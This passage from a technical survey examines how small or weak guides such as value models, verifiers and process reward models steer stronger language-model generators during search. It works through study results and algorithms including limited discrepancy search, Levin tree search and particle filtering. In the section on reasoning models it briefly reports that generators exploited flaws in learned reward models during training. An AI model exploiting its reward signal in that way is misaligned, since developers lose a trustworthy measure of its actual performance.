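### Fewer bad options and smaller differences

A stronger generator can make a weak guide safer because the guide can only choose among the candidates it receives. If a generator is right 95 percent of the time and the search draws four independent candidates, all four are correct 81 percent of the time, so even a guide that picked a wrong answer whenever one was available would be 81 percent accurate. With a generator that is right half the time, the same guide would be 6 percent accurate. This protection shrinks as the search draws more candidates. If it draws 100 from the better generator, all of them are correct only 0.6 percent of the time,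 so a guide that ranks mistakes highest will nearly always choose one.

A stronger generator can also make the guide less useful. If the candidates are almost equally good, noise in the scores determines which one is chosen. The formula for selection gain in best-of-*N* gives a gain of about 1.1 from 100 candidates when quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the guide's error has a standard deviation of 2. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.2, the gain falls to 0.05. A perfect guide's gain is proportional to the spread of quality, so it falls only from 2.5 to 0.5. The noisy guide's gain is roughly proportional to the square of the spread once its errors are much larger than the differences in quality.

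The same change shows up in the selection error, the probability that the guide prefers the worse of two candidates. For normal distributions it equals

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ = q/√(q² + e²) is the correlation between score and quality, *q* is the spread of quality and *e* that of the error. In the example it rises from 35 to 47 percent, although the guide has not changed.

Both arguments assume that a stronger generator's candidates are more alike, but for tasks with right and wrong answers, whether they are depends on the problem. If the generator succeeds with probability *p*, the standard deviation of quality is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.1 when *p* is 1 percent, 0.5 at 50 percent, and 0.1 again at 99 percent. A new generator's candidates therefore vary more on a hard problem where it raises the success rate from 1 to 50 percent, which gives the guide more to choose between, but they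 hardly vary on a problem where it raises the rate from 50 to 99 percent. As generators improve, the problems on which selection could help become harder, and a weak guide may not be able to judge them.

### More plausible mistakes

Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are correct and the guide accepts 80 percent of them, or 72. If it also accepts 30 percent of the ten wrong ones, 72 of the 75 accepted outputs are correct, an accuracy of 96 percent. If it accepts 80 percent of the wrong ones, 72 of 80 are correct. That is 90 percent, the same as without the guide. In general,

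odds after = odds before × (share of correct outputs accepted) / (share of wrong outputs accepted),

where the odds are the number of correct outputs per wrong one. A developer who measured the 30 percent figure on an old generator would expect 96 percent accuracy from the new one, and could get 90 if its mistakes were more convincing.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how the acceptance rates change. The study used 15 language models as both generators and verifiers on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions on general knowledge and reasoning. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before accepting or rejecting a solution, so it used far more compute than a value model that only returns a score. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if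 it had accepted every correct solution, its acceptance would have multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 for Qwen3-32B.

Every generator made at least one mistake on each problem in the comparison, so the drop is not simply due to strong generators failing only on the hardest problems. The pattern held for nearly every verifier, so it does not depend only on errors that the two Qwen models may share. Grading mistakes could account for part of the drop, since they make up a larger share of apparent failures when real failures are rare.

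Zhou, Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of mistake strong generators make. Weak generators often contradict themselves, while strong ones are more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the wrong starting point. Another language model checked the solutions for surface errors and found fewer as the generators got stronger.

Whether a verifier recognises a *correct* solution depends more on the difficulty of the problem. Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which fails when they cannot solve it. When verifiers rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39 percent of the rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A guide weaker than its generator will often fail in this way.

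The researchers had GPT-4o check 64 solutions per problem and measured the accuracy of those it accepted. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, this filtering narrowed the accuracy gap between two Gemma generators, of 9 and 27 billion parameters, from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy rose most for generators of low to medium strength. With strong generators, the gain was at most 10 points, and a 7-billion-parameter verifier did nearly as well as GPT-4o. So a small guide can match a large one when the generator is strong, but mainly because neither helps much.

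Verifiers still accepted nearly all the correct solutions by strong generators, so their verdicts were uninformative more often than they were harmful.

### Small guides with larger generators

Several experiments, including the value-guided search of Wang and colleagues, use a small guide to steer a larger generator. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (Hong, Yu and Pan, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter guide on samples from the 7-billion-parameter generator that it later guided. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) steered models of up to 70 billion parameters with pairs of much smaller models. *W2S-AlignTree* uses the same kind of guide with Monte Carlo tree search instead of beam search.

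In the table, the result without a guide comes from a majority vote over complete attempts for Wang and colleagues, and from ordinary generation for the other papers.

| Experiment | Guide | Generator | Guide trained on this generator's outputs? | Measure of success | Without guide | With guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 billion | DeepSeek, 1.5 billion | Yes | Known answers (%) | 39.7 | 45.7 |
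| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 billion | DeepSeek, 7 billion | Partly | Known answers (%) | 50.5 | 56.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 billion | DeepSeek, 14 billion | Partly | Known answers (%) | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| Hong and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Yes | Known answers (%) | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| Zhou, Liu and colleagues | Two models of 7 billion | Llama 3, 70 billion | No | Wins according to GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 34.4 | 37.9 |
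| *W2S-AlignTree* | Two models of 124 million | Llama 3, 8 billion | No | Reward model's score | 1.89 | 2.19 |

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, guidance improved accuracy by 6.0 and 5.9 points with the smaller generators but by only 1.4 points with the largest, which is little more than the variation between runs. With guidance, the largest generator's accuracy fell from 67.0 to 59.6 percent on the 2025 AIME competition, or about two problems out of 30, but rose on the other three competitions.

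The drop has at least three possible causes. The largest generator had the smallest search budget, equivalent to 64 complete attempts, compared with 256 and 128 for the others. Its mistakes may also have been harder to detect. Wang and colleagues suspect that its reasoning was too different from the guide's training data, in which larger models wrote some of the openings but none of the endings.

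Even with the smallest generator, search accounts for only part of the gain. Using the guide only to weight the votes of complete solutions gave 43.2 percent, so steering the generation added 2.5 of the 6.0 points. Some of the gain may also have little to do with mathematics, since a guide that only recognised rambling would have helped. Up to half of the small generator's unguided outputs hit the length limit, and the guide had learned to treat unfinished solutions as failures. Guided solutions were about 12 percent shorter.

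Hong and colleagues' gain of 16.9 points on MATH-500 looks much larger because they compared it with a single attempt. Despite the method's name, the experiment used best-of-16, not a tree search. The paper also lists 73.9 percent for 16 samples without a guide, which would reduce the gain to 0.7 points. It is unclear how the generator alone achieved this, because the paper describes the figure both as random selection, which should give about 57.7 percent, and as an upper bound, which it elsewhere puts at 88.6 percent.

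The same experiment includes a stronger version of the generator, trained with reinforcement learning, that solves 74.7 percent of problems in a single attempt. Hong and colleagues did not report what the guide adds to that version. On the problems that the stronger version failed in all 16 attempts, picking one of the original generator's solutions at random was right 2.7 percent of the time. Two guides with standard training objectives were right 1.7 percent of the time, less often than random picking. The new guide, which learns to make the score of a partial solution equal the sum of the scores of its observed continuations, was right 6.9 percent of the time. All three guides had learned from the original generator's outputs, so training on the outputs of the generator being guided was not enough to make a guide reliable where correct solutions are rare.

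### Why a weak model can improve a stronger one's style

The guides in the last two rows of the table consist of a small model before and after training on human preferences. The score of a text is

log π_tuned(*y*) − log π_untuned(*y*),

the amount by which training made the text more likely. If the tuned model gives a polite phrase a probability of 0.02 and the untuned one gives it 0.01, the phrase adds log 2, or about 0.7. A technical term that both models consider equally improbable adds nothing. Much of what the small models don't know therefore cancels out, and the score mainly reflects what the preference training taught. This explains how models that won only about 10 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo could raise the win rate of a 70-billion-parameter model that already won 34.4 percent. But a factual mistake that neither small model can detect cancels out too.

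Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that the same guides helped little or not at all with best-of-*N*, but did better with a beam search that scored short pieces of text. The search also raised the win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which the researchers could access only through OpenAI's API, from 16.0 to 20.1 percent.

In the instruction-following test in *W2S-AlignTree*, a pair of Llama models with 1 billion parameters guided four generators of 7 to 8 billion, each with and without additional fine-tuning. The stronger, further-tuned versions all gained from guidance, but less on average than the less-tuned versions. According to one reward model, the average gain was 0.17 for the further-tuned versions and 0.53 for the less-tuned ones. According to a second, the gains were 0.97 and 1.70. The tuned model in the guiding pair scored 0.64 on the first measure, and four of the eight generators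 scored higher than that without guidance.

Both experiments measured success with learned scores, so neither of these two methods has been shown to produce more correct answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues leave open whether their search would help on tasks with ground-truth answers.

### Guides trained on another model's outputs

The most systematic evidence on mismatch comes from *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which combined seven process reward models, of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with Llama and Qwen generators of various sizes. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, search on MATH-500 improved steadily with larger budgets when the guide came from the Skywork or Qwen2.5-Math series. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow guides, search remained poor and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. Best-of-*N* usually beat search with these weaker guides, probably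 because search applies the guide's misjudgements at every step.

The two RLHFlow guides show how training data can influence the search. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B, the model they later guided, but one was trained on a Mistral model's solutions and the other on a DeepSeek model's. The Mistral solutions averaged 237 tokens and the DeepSeek solutions 333. At the same nominal budget, searches with the DeepSeek-trained guide produced nearly twice as much text as searches with the Mistral-trained one. In one example, the Mistral-trained guide gave high scores to short steps that led to a wrong answer.

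Mismatch does not always ruin a guide, since the successful Skywork and Qwen guides had not been trained on Llama 3.1 solutions either. But success with one generator is weak evidence of success with another. Wang and colleagues tried the 7-billion-parameter Qwen guide on the long reasoning of their smallest DeepSeek generator. It scored 40.2 percent, compared with 39.7 for a majority vote. Their own guide, less than a quarter of the Qwen guide's size, scored 45.7. The two guides also differ in what they predict, so mismatch may not explain the whole gap. A third guide, trained on the same DeepSeek data as Wang's guide but to compare solutions instead of predicting success, scored 42.3 percent.

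Liu and colleagues also measured how the gain changes with the size of the generator. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, in percent. The last column is the share of the majority vote's errors that guidance removed.

| Generator's parameters | One attempt | Majority vote | Best guided result | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 | 55 |
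| 1.5 billion | 54.4 | 68.4 | 85.6 | 54 |
| 7 billion | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 45 |
| 32 billion | 82.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 28 |
| 72 billion | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 36 |

The gain over a majority vote falls from 29.2 points to 4.6 as the generator gets stronger. Much of this fall is unavoidable, because a generator that is already right 87 percent of the time leaves fewer errors to correct. But the share of errors removed also falls, which fits the finding that strong generators' mistakes are harder to catch. These results overstate what a small guide can do, because they use the best settings found and some very large guides. For example, the 7-billion-parameter generator reached 91.0 percent with a 72-billion-parameter guide and 88.0 percent with a guide of its own size.

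Small generators did better when the guide selected every step, and the largest did better with best-of-*N*. Liu and colleagues explain that large models can get through the intermediate steps without help.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, often checking its work and trying other approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained such models with reinforcement learning. For mathematics and code, the developers used fixed rules to reward correct final answers and proper formatting. They avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen generators exploit flaws in those reward models during large-scale training.

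*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that they had also tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search early in the project and given up on both. Process reward models were a poor fit because general reasoning does not divide naturally into small steps, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. The generator could also exploit a learned step reward, which would have needed repeated retraining. Tree search was difficult partly because it is hard to train a value model that can score text token by token, and without a good one the generator could not keep improving through search.

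This negative report concerns training, which exploits a guide's flaws more than search does. Wang and colleagues also scored blocks of 4,096 tokens, so they did not have to define a step, and accuracy fell when they used smaller blocks.

Reasoning models can improve substantially with repeated attempts and no guide. A majority vote over repeated attempts raised the 2024 AIME score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only with the rule-based rewards, from 77.9 to 86.7 percent. Liu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 63.3 percent on the same competition with one attempt and 83.3 percent with guidance. But Wang and colleagues got 77.1 percent from that model with a majority vote alone and 82.2 percent with their guide, so most of the improvement over a single attempt did not require a guide.

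With small reasoning models from early 2025, an external guide scored several points higher than a majority vote, but at 14 billion parameters the benefit was doubtful. None of these experiments used a frontier model from 2026, so they don't show whether current reasoning models still benefit. A small guide may help them less, because a model that checks its own work has already removed many obvious mistakes, and those that remain are the kind verifiers tend to miss. Wang and colleagues recommend training new value models on the outputs of similarly capable generators. This should reduce the mismatch, but a small guide may still be unable to recognise subtle mistakes.

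### Judging research proposals

A large model can still be a weak guide if the task is hard to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. They did so because automating such research requires models that can evaluate ideas, for which there is no exact check. On the benchmark's 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5, a large Anthropic model, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, with a standard error of about 5 points. Guessing would give 50 percent, and human experts are estimated to reach 77 percent.

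The formula for selection error gives a rough estimate of how useful such a judge would be as a guide. If quality and error are normally distributed, 60 percent agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 between score and quality, and best-of-*N* would achieve 31 percent of a perfect judge's gain. At 77 percent agreement, it would achieve 75 percent. Both estimated gains are probably too high for ordinary proposals, because the benchmark kept only labels the researchers were very confident in, and those pairs are likely to differ more clearly. The benchmark also defines quality as what researchers prefer, not as which project would have succeeded.

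If a stronger generator then halved the spread in quality among the proposals and the judge's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to 0.16. A perfect judge's gain would be half as large as before, and selection with this judge would achieve 16 percent of it.

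## Which search procedures tolerate a weak guide?

A developer who cannot get a better guide can choose a search that depends on it less. Greedy search and narrow beam search follow the guide at every step, so one bad score can trap them in the wrong branch. Other procedures allow for a few wrong choices, rely partly on the generator's probabilities, choose randomly with odds based on the scores, or estimate each score's uncertainty.

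### Assuming few mistakes

Limited discrepancy search assumes that the guide is right at most steps. *Limited Discrepancy Search* (Harvey and Ginsberg, 1995) introduced the method for trees with two options per step. The search first takes the guide's preferred option at every step. If that path fails, it tries the paths that go against the guide once, then twice, and so on. In a tree of depth 20, one path never goes against the guide, 20 do so once and 190 do so twice, for a total of 211 of the tree's 1,048,576 paths.

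Ordinary backtracking also starts with the guide's preferred path, but it revises the latest decision first. If the first step was wrong, it has to rule out all 524,288 paths below that step before it tries the other first step. Limited discrepancy search changes the first step on its second path. This is useful because guides tend to make more mistakes near the root, where most of the problem is still unsolved. *Depth-Bounded Discrepancy Search* (Walsh, 1997) concentrates the search even more on disagreements with the guide near the root.

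Suppose only one path is correct and the guide picks the wrong option 10 percent of the time, independently at each of 20 steps. Always following the guide then succeeds 12 percent of the time. Allowing one disagreement with the guide raises this to 39 percent, and allowing two raises it to 68 percent.

Harvey and Ginsberg calculated the benefit of limited discrepancy search for a tree of depth 30 with about a billion paths, a million of them correct. They assumed a guide that chose correctly seven times in eight when one option was a dead end and the other was not. Limited discrepancy search reached an 80 percent chance of success after 11 paths, while random sampling needed about 1,300. Limited discrepancy search did slightly worse than random sampling when the guide was no better than a coin toss.

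They also tested it on 13 job-shop scheduling problems, where the goal is the shortest timetable for a set of machines. With 500,000 nodes per problem, its schedules were on average 4.9 percent longer than the best known. It clearly beat ordinary backtracking and random sampling, but three other simple methods averaged 4.2 to 4.9 percent. The best result, 3.68 percent, came from a version that also backtracked over up to four nodes, so choices that failed quickly did not count as disagreements.

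The original algorithm repeats earlier paths whenever it raises the limit, so it follows 233 paths instead of 211 in the first example. *Improved Limited Discrepancy Search* removes this repetition. Language models increase the number of paths more because they have more than two candidates per step. With four candidates and 20 steps, 1,771 paths have at most two disagreements. Harvey and Ginsberg suggest allowing only the guide's second choice as an alternative, which reduces the number to 211 but can miss the right step.

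The method also needs an exact check to identify a correct answer. If the guide had to pick the best of 211 finished answers instead, overestimation bias would return. The method also performs poorly when the guide makes the same error several times along one solution. If a solution needs six steps of a kind that the guide always ranks second, the search may have to try 60,460 paths to find it.

### Following the generator's probabilities

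A strong generator already gives useful guidance, because it assigns higher probabilities to steps it considers more suitable. Levin tree search, which Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, introduced, uses only these probabilities. It keeps a queue of partial outputs and always expands the one with the lowest

d(*s*) / π(*s*),

where d is the number of steps so far and π is the product of their probabilities. The search expands at most as many nodes as the lowest value of this ratio among the solutions.

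For a 10-step solution in which each step has probability 0.9, the path's probability is about 0.35, so the bound is 10 / 0.35, or about 29 expansions. If each step has probability 0.5, the bound is 10,240. A single improbable step can also raise the bound sharply. If nine steps have probability 0.9 and one has probability 0.01, the bound is about 2,600.

To prove the bound, let *c* be the solution's ratio of depth to probability. When the search reaches the solution, it has expanded only nodes with ratios of at most *c*, so every branch of the searched tree ends at a node whose depth is at most *c* times its probability. The ends of different branches are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and their depths add up to at most *c*. Every expanded node lies on one of these branches, so the search has expanded at most *c* nodes.

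Levin's ratio, depth divided by probability, prevents the search from following one branch forever. A generator that has started to repeat itself may give each further repetition a probability close to 1, so a search ordered by probability alone could follow the repetition indefinitely. Each repetition also adds depth, which raises the ratio until the search turns to another branch.

The bound for Levin tree search depends on the single best solution, which is a disadvantage when there are many solutions. Suppose there are 1,000 solutions, each 10 steps long and each with a probability of 0.0005. Levin tree search may need up to 20,000 expansions, but a random attempt succeeds half the time, so repeated sampling needs about two attempts, or 20 expansions. Orseau and colleagues therefore recommend sampling when many paths lead to the goal and Levin tree search when very few do. Text generation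 often has many such paths, because a generator can phrase one argument in many ways.

### Adding a heuristic

Levin tree search doesn't use a heuristic, so a bad one cannot affect it. It assigns each node a cost of d/π, where d is the node's depth and π is the probability the policy gives to the path reaching it. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (Orseau and Lelis, 2021) adds a heuristic by multiplying this cost by a factor η of at least 1, which is higher for less promising nodes. If h estimates the remaining steps, one choice is η = (d + h)/d, which makes the cost (d + h)/π.

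Their bound multiplies Levin's bound by

η⁺(solution) × Σ π(*s*) / η⁺(*s*),

where the sum runs over the ends of the searched branches and η⁺ is η, raised where necessary so that the cost never falls along a path. A good heuristic gives high factors to bad branches, which makes the sum small. A bad one gives a high factor to a node on the way to the solution, which makes the first term large. If h never overestimates the remaining steps, the first term is 1 and the bound is never worse than Levin's.

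The same heuristic error can raise the bound on the search more when it comes later in the solution. For example, with the solution of ten steps of probability 0.9, a heuristic might set the factor η to 1 at every node except one on the solution path, where it wrongly sets η to 100. If the error comes after the first step, that node's score rises from 1.1 to 111, and the bound on the whole search rises from 29 to 111. If it comes after the ninth step, the bound rises to about 2,300. As long as η never exceeds 100, the bound is at most 100 times Levin's.

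Orseau and Lelis tested their method on three puzzles, with 1,000 test problems each: Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares; The Witness, which requires a path that separates coloured cells; and a five-by-five sliding-tile puzzle. The table gives the number of problems solved. The extrapolating version of their method also estimates the probability of the rest of the path, by assuming that the remaining steps will be about as probable as those so far.

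| Search | Uses | Sokoban | The Witness | Sliding tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | Heuristic | 914 | 290 | 0 |
| Weighted A* | Heuristic and path length | 1,000 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Levin tree search | Policy and path length | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 |
| AlphaZero-style search | Policy and heuristic | 229 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Policy-guided heuristic search | All three | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 |
| The same, extrapolating | All three | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

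The policy corresponds to the generator's probabilities. In The Witness, where a good heuristic was hard to learn, greedy search solved less than a third of the problems. Weighted A* solved nearly all of them but needed about 18,000 expansions on average, compared with about 500 for Levin tree search. On the sliding tiles, where heuristics work well, Levin tree search solved almost none of the problems. Only the extrapolating search solved every problem. Each method trained its own networks on the problems it solved, so a low score may reflect poor learning as well as poor search.

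The AlphaZero-style search in the table is Monte Carlo tree search with a rule that gives each step *a* the priority

average score + c × π(*a* | *s*) × √N / (1 + N(*a*)),

where *N* counts all visits to the options at that point, N(*a*) counts visits to *a*, and *c* is a constant. The second term lets the generator's probabilities compensate for a low score. Suppose the guide keeps scoring a good step at 0.2 and a bad one at 0.6, while the generator gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With c = 1, the good step gets about 21 of the first 100 visits but only about 220 of the first 10,000. The search never abandons it, but the guide's error gains influence as the budget grows. Orseau and Lelis note that this kind of search has no guarantee on the amount of work comparable to Levin's.

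### Levin tree search with language models

Pendurkar and Sharon applied Levin tree search to four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. At each expansion, the model generated three possible next steps, and the search used the probabilities the model assigned to them. They mainly compared this method with depth-first search, which always continues from the best-looking step. For two of the three kinds of task, depth-first search also used the model's evaluation of each step.

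With budgets large enough for depth-first search to finish an answer to every problem, Levin tree search was at least as accurate as depth-first search in all 28 combinations of model and task. The largest difference was on PrOntoQA, a test of multi-step deduction, where Levin tree search raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 49.0 to 70.4 percent. The same model improved from 19.0 to 28.6 percent on Blocksworld problems that need four actions. At one smaller budget, depth-first search was slightly more accurate because it finishes an answer sooner.

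This search stops at the first finished answer and has no exact way to check it. The adapted guarantee therefore only limits the work needed to reach some answer, which may be wrong, and the search can't correct a generator that is confidently wrong. The experiment also didn't include a separate small guide, so it shows that the generator's probabilities can replace self-grading but doesn't test whether they are better than a trained value model.

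The guarantee also becomes very weak for ordinary prose. A step of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.12. For ten such steps, the bound is about 14 billion expansions, although a tree with three options per step has only 88,573 nodes down to that depth. The search may still expand nodes in a good order, but the theorem no longer explains why.

Pendurkar and Sharon also varied how sharply the search distinguished between probabilities, using four-action Blocksworld problems and a 3-billion-parameter model. With very sharp distinctions, the search behaved like depth-first search, and accuracy levelled off at about 8.5 percent. Moderate settings reached 10.5 to 12 percent in the same 20 seconds. When the search treated all steps almost equally, accuracy was 2.1 percent.

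### Sampling instead of taking the maximum

Particle filtering takes into account the size of a lead in the guide's score, whereas beam search treats a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 0.5. *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the generator extends each of *N* partial solutions by one step and a process reward model scores the results. The program then draws *N* partial solutions from this set, with replacement, and repeats the process. The probability of drawing each one is proportional to the exponential of its score, so weaker partial solutions can survive.

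If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the highest-scored partial solution is at most *e* (about 2.7) times as likely to be drawn as the lowest-scored one. One wrong score therefore has a limited effect, but a persistent error compounds. If the guide underrates a good branch by 0.4 at each of ten steps, the branch's relative weight falls by a factor of *e*⁴ (about 55).

Particle filtering takes about as much computation as generating *N* complete answers, provided that answers with the same beginning share the computation for it. Puri and colleagues compared it with best-of-*N* and with a form of beam search that explores several separate subtrees. All three used the same 7-billion-parameter guide and a budget of 64 answers. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, best-of-*N* solved 58.6 percent, the beam search 65.7 percent and particle filtering 74.4 percent. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger generator,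 the results were much closer, at 83.0, 85.4 and 87.0 percent. The guide was about as large as both generators, so the experiment doesn't test a small guide with a large generator.

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Stephen Zhao and colleagues introduced for language models in 2024, corrects earlier scores. It multiplies a partial solution's weight by the ratio of its new score to its previous one. If the guide scores a partial solution at 0.2 and then at 0.8 at the next step, its weight quadruples. Over a complete solution, the intermediate scores cancel and only the last one affects the weight, provided the solution wasn't discarded while its score was low.

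### Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, sample each solution separately instead of making partial solutions compete. The generator proposes a next step. A process reward model gives the step a score *v*, and an outcome value model gives the resulting partial solution a score *q*, both between 0 and 1. The program accepts the step with probability

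(v × q)^α.

If a step is rejected, the generator proposes another, up to five in all. If all five are rejected, the program picks one of them at random, favoring those with higher acceptance probabilities. It writes five solutions this way and takes a majority vote on their answers.

The exponent α sets how strongly the guides affect which steps the program accepts. At α = 0, the program accepts every step. At α = 1, it accepts a step with v × q = 0.8 twice as often as one with 0.4, and at α = 10 about 1,000 times as often.

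A large exponent also magnifies errors. Fadeeva and colleagues show that if the logarithm of a solution's score is off by at most δ, the error changes the solution's weight by at most a factor of

e^(αδ).

The total variation distance between the intended and actual distributions is then at most tanh(αδ/2), where δ is the error for the whole solution. If a score is 10 percent too high, the factor is 1.1 at α = 1 and 2.6 at α = 10. For a δ of this size, the distance is at most 0.05 at α = 1 and 0.44 at α = 10. If the score is a product of ten step scores and each is 10 percent too high, the factor at α = 10 is about 14,000.

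Another theorem shows that, with exact guidance, the limit of five proposals distorts the intended distribution only when all five fail. Such failures made up an average of 46 percent of steps at α = 1 and 67 percent at α = 10, although Fadeeva and colleagues call them relatively infrequent. The theorem therefore gives limited reassurance about the settings that worked best.

The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and guides built on a 7-billion-parameter process reward model for mathematics. The guides are large, but the science, commonsense and logic questions were outside their domain. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the five tests and the average over all five. The last column gives the estimated computation per MATH problem, in trillions of operations.

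| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 47.9 | 2 |
| Majority vote, 25 attempts | 76.5 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.2 | 45 |
| Vote weighted by the guide, 25 attempts | 80.5 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 59.4 | 253 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 77.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 46.0 | 339 |
| Beam search on chance of success, then majority vote | 79.0 | 66.6 | 49.5 | 60.7 | 217 |
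| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 78.7 | 65.2 | 46.3 | 57.5 | 288 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, α = 1 | 80.1 | 66.5 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 195 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, α = 10 | 81.1 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 63.1 | 290 |

Beam search guided by step correctness did well on MATH but worse than a single unguided attempt on the science and commonsense questions. In one example, it got stuck computing more and more terms of a number sequence. The guide gave each step a perfect score because it was correct, although none brought the proof closer.

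Some of the new method's advantage comes from using two guides. Beam search with a majority vote averaged 60.8 percent when it used both guides' scores, so the sampling rule accounts for about 2.3 points at α = 10 and 1.1 points at α = 5. Fadeeva and colleagues tried four exponents on the test problems, so a developer should expect slightly lower accuracy than the best result. On smaller samples of 100 problems, accuracy usually peaked at exponents of about 3 to 5.

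Sampling does not help if the guide consistently gives wrong reasoning higher scores than correct reasoning. One question was whether "pink" would be on a dictionary page that runs from "parrot" to "property". The guide gave higher scores to solutions that discussed whether the words were related in meaning instead of checking alphabetical order. The guided search answered incorrectly, although most unguided attempts were correct.

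### Estimating the guide's uncertainty

A value model that estimates its own uncertainty can show which of its scores are less reliable. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) developed such a model in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* after finding that beam search often prunes correct partial solutions. Their model adds a random term to its usual score. Training shrinks this term for partial solutions like those in the training data and leaves it large for unfamiliar ones.

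The search uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for every candidate, keeps the candidate with the highest draw, and repeats until it has enough different candidates. Suppose one candidate has an average score of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has an average of 0.5. If the draws are independent and normally distributed, the second candidate gets the higher draw about 0.2 percent of the time when its standard deviation is also 0.05, and about 26 percent of the time when it is 0.3.

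Yu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral generator. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling without a guide | 52.9 | 84.7 | 90.8 |
| Beam search with ordinary scores | 75.4 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Beam search with Thompson sampling | 67.8 | 87.5 | 90.5 |

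At 16 solutions, uncertainty estimates removed most of the harm but did not make guidance worthwhile, because repeated sampling did as well without a guide and without generating eight continuations for each partial solution. The estimates also measure unfamiliarity rather than error, so a guide trained on thousands of long, correct solutions may score the next long one wrongly with low estimated uncertainty.

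Thompson sampling gives uncertain candidates an extra chance of being selected, which suits tasks where an exact check determines the final answer. When the guide's scores determine the answer, a more suitable approach is to discount high scores that may be errors, as pessimistic selection and the penalty for unusual Atari actions do. Error-minimizing minimax uses estimated error rates to decide how deep to search.

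A program can also use the guide to decide how many solutions to generate. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) and *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) adapt this number to the estimated chance of success. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, seven attempts include a correct answer 99 percent of the time. If the guide estimates 50 percent but the true chance is 5 percent, seven attempts include a correct answer only 30 percent of the time. An overoptimistic guide therefore makes the program stop too early on the problems that need the most attempts.

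### The price of caution when the guide is good

Limited discrepancy search loses almost no efficiency when the guide is good, because it tries the guide's preferred path first and stops if that path is correct. Levin tree search loses the most. In the example with ten steps of probability 0.5, it may need 10,240 expansions, while a perfect guide would lead straight to the solution. Policy-guided heuristic search can recover much of this loss, but a ceiling on η limits the benefit of good scores as well as the damage from bad ones. With a ceiling of 100, a perfect heuristic would lower the bound in this example to a little over 100.

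With only one finished solution on GSM8K, Thompson sampling, which uses uncertainty estimates, reached 67.8 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for ordinary beam search. At that budget the guide's top choice was usually worth following, and Thompson sampling's random draws sometimes replaced it with a worse one. VGB tolerates a weak guide but is slow, needing about *H*² steps even with a perfect guide. Pessimistic selection rejects some outputs that deserve their high scores.

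How often sampling picks the worse step depends on how sharply the procedure distinguishes between scores. If the generator proposes a step scored 0.8 and one scored 0.4 equally often, accepting each with a probability equal to its score selects the better one two times in three. The chance of getting the better step in all ten of ten such choices is 1.7 percent. Raising the scores to the power α = 10 increases that chance to 99 percent. On MATH, where the guides were scoring familiar kinds of problems, Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency did at least as well as beam search at both exponents, so the results did not show the disadvantage that theory predicts for sampling. But with an exponent that suits a good guide, a bad guide's scores would determine almost every choice, and the developer cannot tell from the scores alone which kind of guide they have.

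## How can one test a guide before relying on it?

A guide can score most outputs in a test set correctly and still make a search worse. Searching changes which outputs the guide scores, and the result depends mainly on the highest scores, where overestimates are most common.

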